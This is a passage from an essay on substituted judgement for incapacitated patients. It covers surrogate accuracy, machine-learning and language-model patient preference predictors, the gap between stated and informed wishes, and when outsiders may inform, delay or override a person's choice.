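Doctors cannot warn a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia. The usual standard for such cases is *substituted judgement*, under which a surrogate, often a close relative, should make the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that this standard combines a factual question with a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if she had been able to decide, and the claim is that others should act on the answer. Under the main alternative, the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose whatever is best for the patient overall. Surrogates often have little written guidance. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* reports that most people never write an advance directive, a statement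 of the treatment they would want, and that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises.

The factual question is what the patient would choose if she regained capacity, but this leaves open what she would know when choosing. Suppose a woman always said she would want doctors to restart her heart, because television dramas had convinced her that this usually works. Her daughter could report that wish, or try to work out what her mother would have said after a doctor explained the real chances. The second approach fits medical practice better, since a doctor would have to explain the chances to a capable patient before asking her to decide. It is also harder, because the daughter has to predict how her mother would have reacted to information she never received.

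Surrogates often get even the first reading wrong. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of studies from 1966 to 2005 in which surrogates mispredicted patients' wishes in hypothetical scenarios about 32 per cent of the time, often because they assumed that patients shared their own preferences. Earlier conversations between patients and surrogates make surrogates less likely to say "I don't know", but not clearly more accurate, so surrogates who would otherwise have admitted that they did not know may sometimes give a wrong answer instead.

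Meier and colleagues also studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same survey. Depending on the question, between 35 and 81 per cent correctly identified their partner's answer. On average they got 5.1 of 11 questions about what mattered at the end of life exactly right, and 1.9 of 3 questions about medical treatment. Yet more than 80 per cent felt they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. People who felt this way were more accurate than the others, but many of them must have had gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of, and they had little reason to start a conversation that might have exposed those gaps.

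A surrogate who gets about two-thirds of the answers right should be compared with a stranger who always guesses the most common preference, rather than with a coin toss. In the Swiss survey, 94.6 per cent wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain their mental capacity, so a stranger who assumed this about everybody would be right almost every time. For resuscitation, which 63.3 per cent wanted, always guessing "yes" would be right 63 per cent of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* even claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That seems too harsh as a general verdict, but a surrogate who is right 68 per cent of the time may know little about the individual patient.

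### Programs that predict what patients want

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a statistical model that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to help estimate what a patient would want when she can no longer decide. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their age, religion, education, health, values and treatment preferences. The model would then estimate the patient's wishes from the answers of people like her.

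Georg Starke and colleagues have now built a prototype that uses machine learning. Technical University of Munich's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes it as the first of its kind. The prototype is based on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey that Meier and colleagues also used. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, quote its developers as reporting an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent, on a par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. How good that accuracy is depends on how often a blind guess would be right on the same questions.

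Critics of such models object that basing a prediction on a patient's group does not respect her own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) respond by proposing a personalised predictor, or P4, which would be a large language model fine-tuned on material by or about the patient. Earp and colleagues have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

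Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents a dilemma. If a patient's emails or posts show what she wanted, people can read them directly and understand them in context. If they do not, the program will still produce a plausible answer, which at best reflects what similar people want. The first half is less convincing than the second, since a program might combine hundreds of faint hints that no relative has time to find. The second is a serious problem when a patient was unaware of a possibility. If she never thought about living with a feeding tube, she may have left no hints about it, and a fluent answer in her own style could hide this from her family.

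### Stated wishes and informed ones

All these accuracy figures concern *stated* preferences. The surrogates in the older studies predicted what patients said about hypothetical scenarios. The Swiss partners predicted each other's answers to a questionnaire, and the machine-learning prototype predicts survey answers too. None of this work tested whether anyone could predict what patients would want if they were better informed.

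The difference matters for resuscitation. *Most ED Patients Overestimate Success of CPR* reports that most emergency patients think CPR works more often than it does, and that many have never had an informed conversation about it. Only 10 to 20 per cent of patients who receive it survive to leave hospital, and about half of those have significant brain damage.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people say they want resuscitation and 40 say they do not. If they learned these figures, 20 of the 60 would change their minds. A program predicts everyone's survey answer perfectly, while a family doctor can tell which 20 would change their minds and so predicts everyone's informed wish perfectly.

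| | Right about stated wishes | Right about informed wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 100 | 80 |
| Family doctor | 80 | 100 |

The program would score higher than the doctor on a test against survey answers, even though the doctor is better at predicting informed wishes. More survey data would not fix this, because the program would only reproduce people's misunderstandings more accurately.

Researchers could reduce the problem by explaining the survival figures before asking people what they want. Earp and colleagues recommend specifying scenarios carefully and comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose capacity and after they recover it. But researchers can explain only the facts they have thought of, and people's wishes change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences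 unpredictably. Some may have changed their minds out of despair, but others may have learned from being ill that a disability was more bearable than they had expected, in which case their later wishes were better informed.

Earp and colleagues report a more promising suggestion, which is to use a predictor while the person can still decide. It could draft an advance directive for her to correct. She would come across questions she had never considered, and the final answers would be her own.

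### What there is to respect

Even a perfect prediction of a person's informed wish would not show that others may act on it. In *Respect for what?*, Grill argues that people should respect one another's choices and preferences, with some priority for preferences that are informed and coherent. A choice is what someone does, and a preference is their overall evaluation of the options. A vegetarian who picks up a beef wrap by mistake has chosen the beef but prefers not to eat it. His colleague has good reason to step in, but it would be somewhat disrespectful to replace the wrap on his tray without saying anything.

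Grill argues that choices matter in themselves, using the example of a man who picks one of two hummus wraps but does not care which he gets. Swapping the wraps would frustrate no preference about them, but Grill thinks it would still be disrespectful. If Grill is right, Mill was too quick to say that turning the walker back involves no real infringement of his liberty. The walker chose to cross, and that is a moral reason not to overrule him, although a weak one compared with the reason to keep him from falling.

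Grill calls informed and coherent preferences "true" preferences. To find them, he starts from the preferences a person already has, rather than asking what a fully informed counterpart would want, and considers only those that the outsider's action would affect. If they cannot all be satisfied in the world as it is, he removes some, giving up as little as possible in number and intensity. Oedipus, for example, prefers marrying Jocasta to marrying any other woman, and prefers marrying any other woman to marrying his mother. Because Jocasta is his mother, he cannot satisfy both preferences.

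This method creates no new wishes, so it avoids many of the problems with informed counterparts. It also gives awareness no special role. Suppose the unaware patient wants her drug with an intensity of 10 and a healthy liver with an intensity of 40. If the drug destroys the liver, she cannot have both, and the method drops her wish for the drug. If the drug is harmless, both wishes remain. As long as nobody knows what the drug does, her doctor cannot tell which case applies.

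One of Grill's variations on the bridge shows that a single warning may not be enough. A man risks crossing an unsafe bridge because he believes it is the only way to save his family, but in fact nothing he does can save them. Telling him about the bridge would probably not stop him, because he would gladly accept the danger for their sake. He would recognise his ignorance about the bridge but still be wrong about his family. Grill thinks it would be callous to let him go. His method supports this judgement because it disregards the man's wish to save his family, which cannot come true, and leaves his wish to survive.

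Grill also thinks that an ordinary walker's actual preferences, taken together, almost certainly favour stopping him even after a warning. This is less convincing. If the walker has understood the warning and still prefers to cross, his preference already reflects the danger. Adding his wish not to fall would count the danger twice.

### Whether "you would have agreed" is a justification

Grill discusses a popular view that others should respect a person's choice unless something impairs it, in which case they should treat her as she would prefer if she were more informed and rational. John Hodson and Donald VanDeveer have defended versions of this view. It allows an outsider to justify interference by appealing to hypothetical consent, the consent a person would have given under better conditions.

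A presumed wish is not permission, because permission is something a person has to give. If you take your neighbour's car without asking, she can complain even if she would have said yes. The entry on informed consent describes a surgeon who takes advantage of a patient's anaesthesia to carry out an experimental procedure. The surgeon could have asked beforehand, so it would be a poor defence to say that the patient would have agreed.

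Defenders sometimes appeal to Kant. According to the same entry, he connected respect with treating people in ways they could possibly or rationally consent to, whether or not they actually do. But a patient could rationally consent to almost any sensible treatment, including one she has just refused, so this standard gives her refusal very little protection.

Hypothetical consent is more useful as evidence of what someone wants than as permission. When a patient is unconscious and someone has to decide for her, what she would have agreed to is an excellent guide. But the surrogate may decide because the patient cannot, not because she has already given permission. This explains why Mill says there must be no time to warn the walker. If there is time, the official can tell him about the bridge and find out what he wants. Likewise, if an algorithm predicts that a patient will be glad of an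 operation she is refusing, her doctor has a good reason to show her the prediction, but that is not a good reason to operate.

### Whose values?

An outsider may sincerely believe he is carrying out someone's informed wish when he is carrying out his own. Grossmann's Choice Architects mixed in their own preferences even when they knew the Chooser's, and relatives often assume that patients want what they would want themselves.

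Programs can make the same mistake less visibly. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records reflect the perspectives of institutions and often contain too little about what marginalised patients prefer. For example, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A program might take the lack of an order as a wish for resuscitation when the patient did not trust the hospital enough to discuss it.

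Grill's own discussion of Jehovah's Witnesses shows how hard it is to keep an outsider's values out of a judgment about a person's wishes. Many Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and many believe that they will live forever in a future paradise on Earth. Grill argues that their wish for eternal life in paradise cannot be fulfilled, so it is not a true preference. Without it, the wish to avoid a transfusion may be weaker than the wish to recover. He concludes that there is some reason to give a Witness a transfusion even against her choice, although he thinks her choice and her actual preferences deserve respect.

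A doctor who shared her faith would reach the opposite conclusion by the same method. The entry on informed consent adds that some Witnesses refuse blood because their religion requires it, not because of what they expect to happen afterwards. Correcting a prediction about paradise would therefore not change their refusal.

Unlike the Witness, Mill's walker would almost certainly thank the official once he heard about the bridge. Yudkowsky's rule for human helpers is that they should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. Under this rule, the official may act but the doctor must stop.

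### Informing, delaying, keeping options open and overriding

An outsider who sees an uninformed wish usually has several options, and they differ in what happens if the outsider is also missing something.

| What the outsider does | When it is easiest to defend | If the outsider has an unknown gap |
|---|---|---|
| Informs the person | She can still decide, and there is time | She may notice the gap |
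| Delays | Waiting is cheap and may bring an answer | The outsider may discover the gap |
| Chooses what others can reverse | Somebody must act before she can decide | Others can correct the mistake later |
| Overrides her wish | Grave harm is almost certain, there is no time to explain, and she would readily agree | The mistake may be permanent |

Informing is usually the best of these because it lets the person use what she knows as well as what the outsider knows. A walker who is warned about a bridge can explain that he has just repaired it. Informing can still mislead the person if the outsider picks only the facts that favour his own view, but she can at least question what he tells her.

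Delay is useful when the patient can no longer answer. Suppose the unaware patient asks for her drug and then has a stroke, which leaves her in pain and unable to make decisions, so her son has to decide for her. He has heard that an unpublished trial found problems. If the rumour is true, the drug has a 0.3 probability of doing serious harm and is worth −2 to her, on the earlier figures. If it is false, the probability is 0.1 and the drug is worth 6. Refusing the drug is worth 0. He can find out whether the rumour is true by contacting the researchers, but she would spend extra days in pain, which is worth −1 to her.

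| His confidence in the rumour | Give the drug now | Check first | Refuse the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Checking is best when the son's confidence in the rumour is between one-half and five-sixths. Above that, he should refuse the drug his mother asked for. But if he feels 90 per cent sure, and people who feel that sure of such rumours are right only 70 per cent of the time, he should use 70 per cent and therefore check. The results for the Swiss couples give relatives some reason to distrust their confidence. The table also leaves out anything the son has never considered, such as a reaction between the drug and his mother's other tablets. The researchers might mention such a reaction if he calls them, but if he refuses without calling, he will probably never hear of it.

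When a decision can't wait, a reversible option is often the safest, such as a low dose that doctors can stop. But what counts as reversible depends partly on the patient's values. Doctors may think that a transfusion keeps a Jehovah's Witness's options open because she can refuse the next one, but she may see it as a violation that nothing can undo. Grill describes a Witness who consents to a transfusion under severe stress and then loses consciousness. If the transfusion is not urgent and he will soon wake up, waiting keeps his options open better.

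Overriding a person's choice requires the most confidence and gives an outsider the fewest chances to find out that he was wrong. An official who keeps everybody off the bridge will go on believing that he has saved their lives, because nobody can cross it and show him that it is sound. He may learn this if he instead stops a walker, explains the danger and lets him decide.
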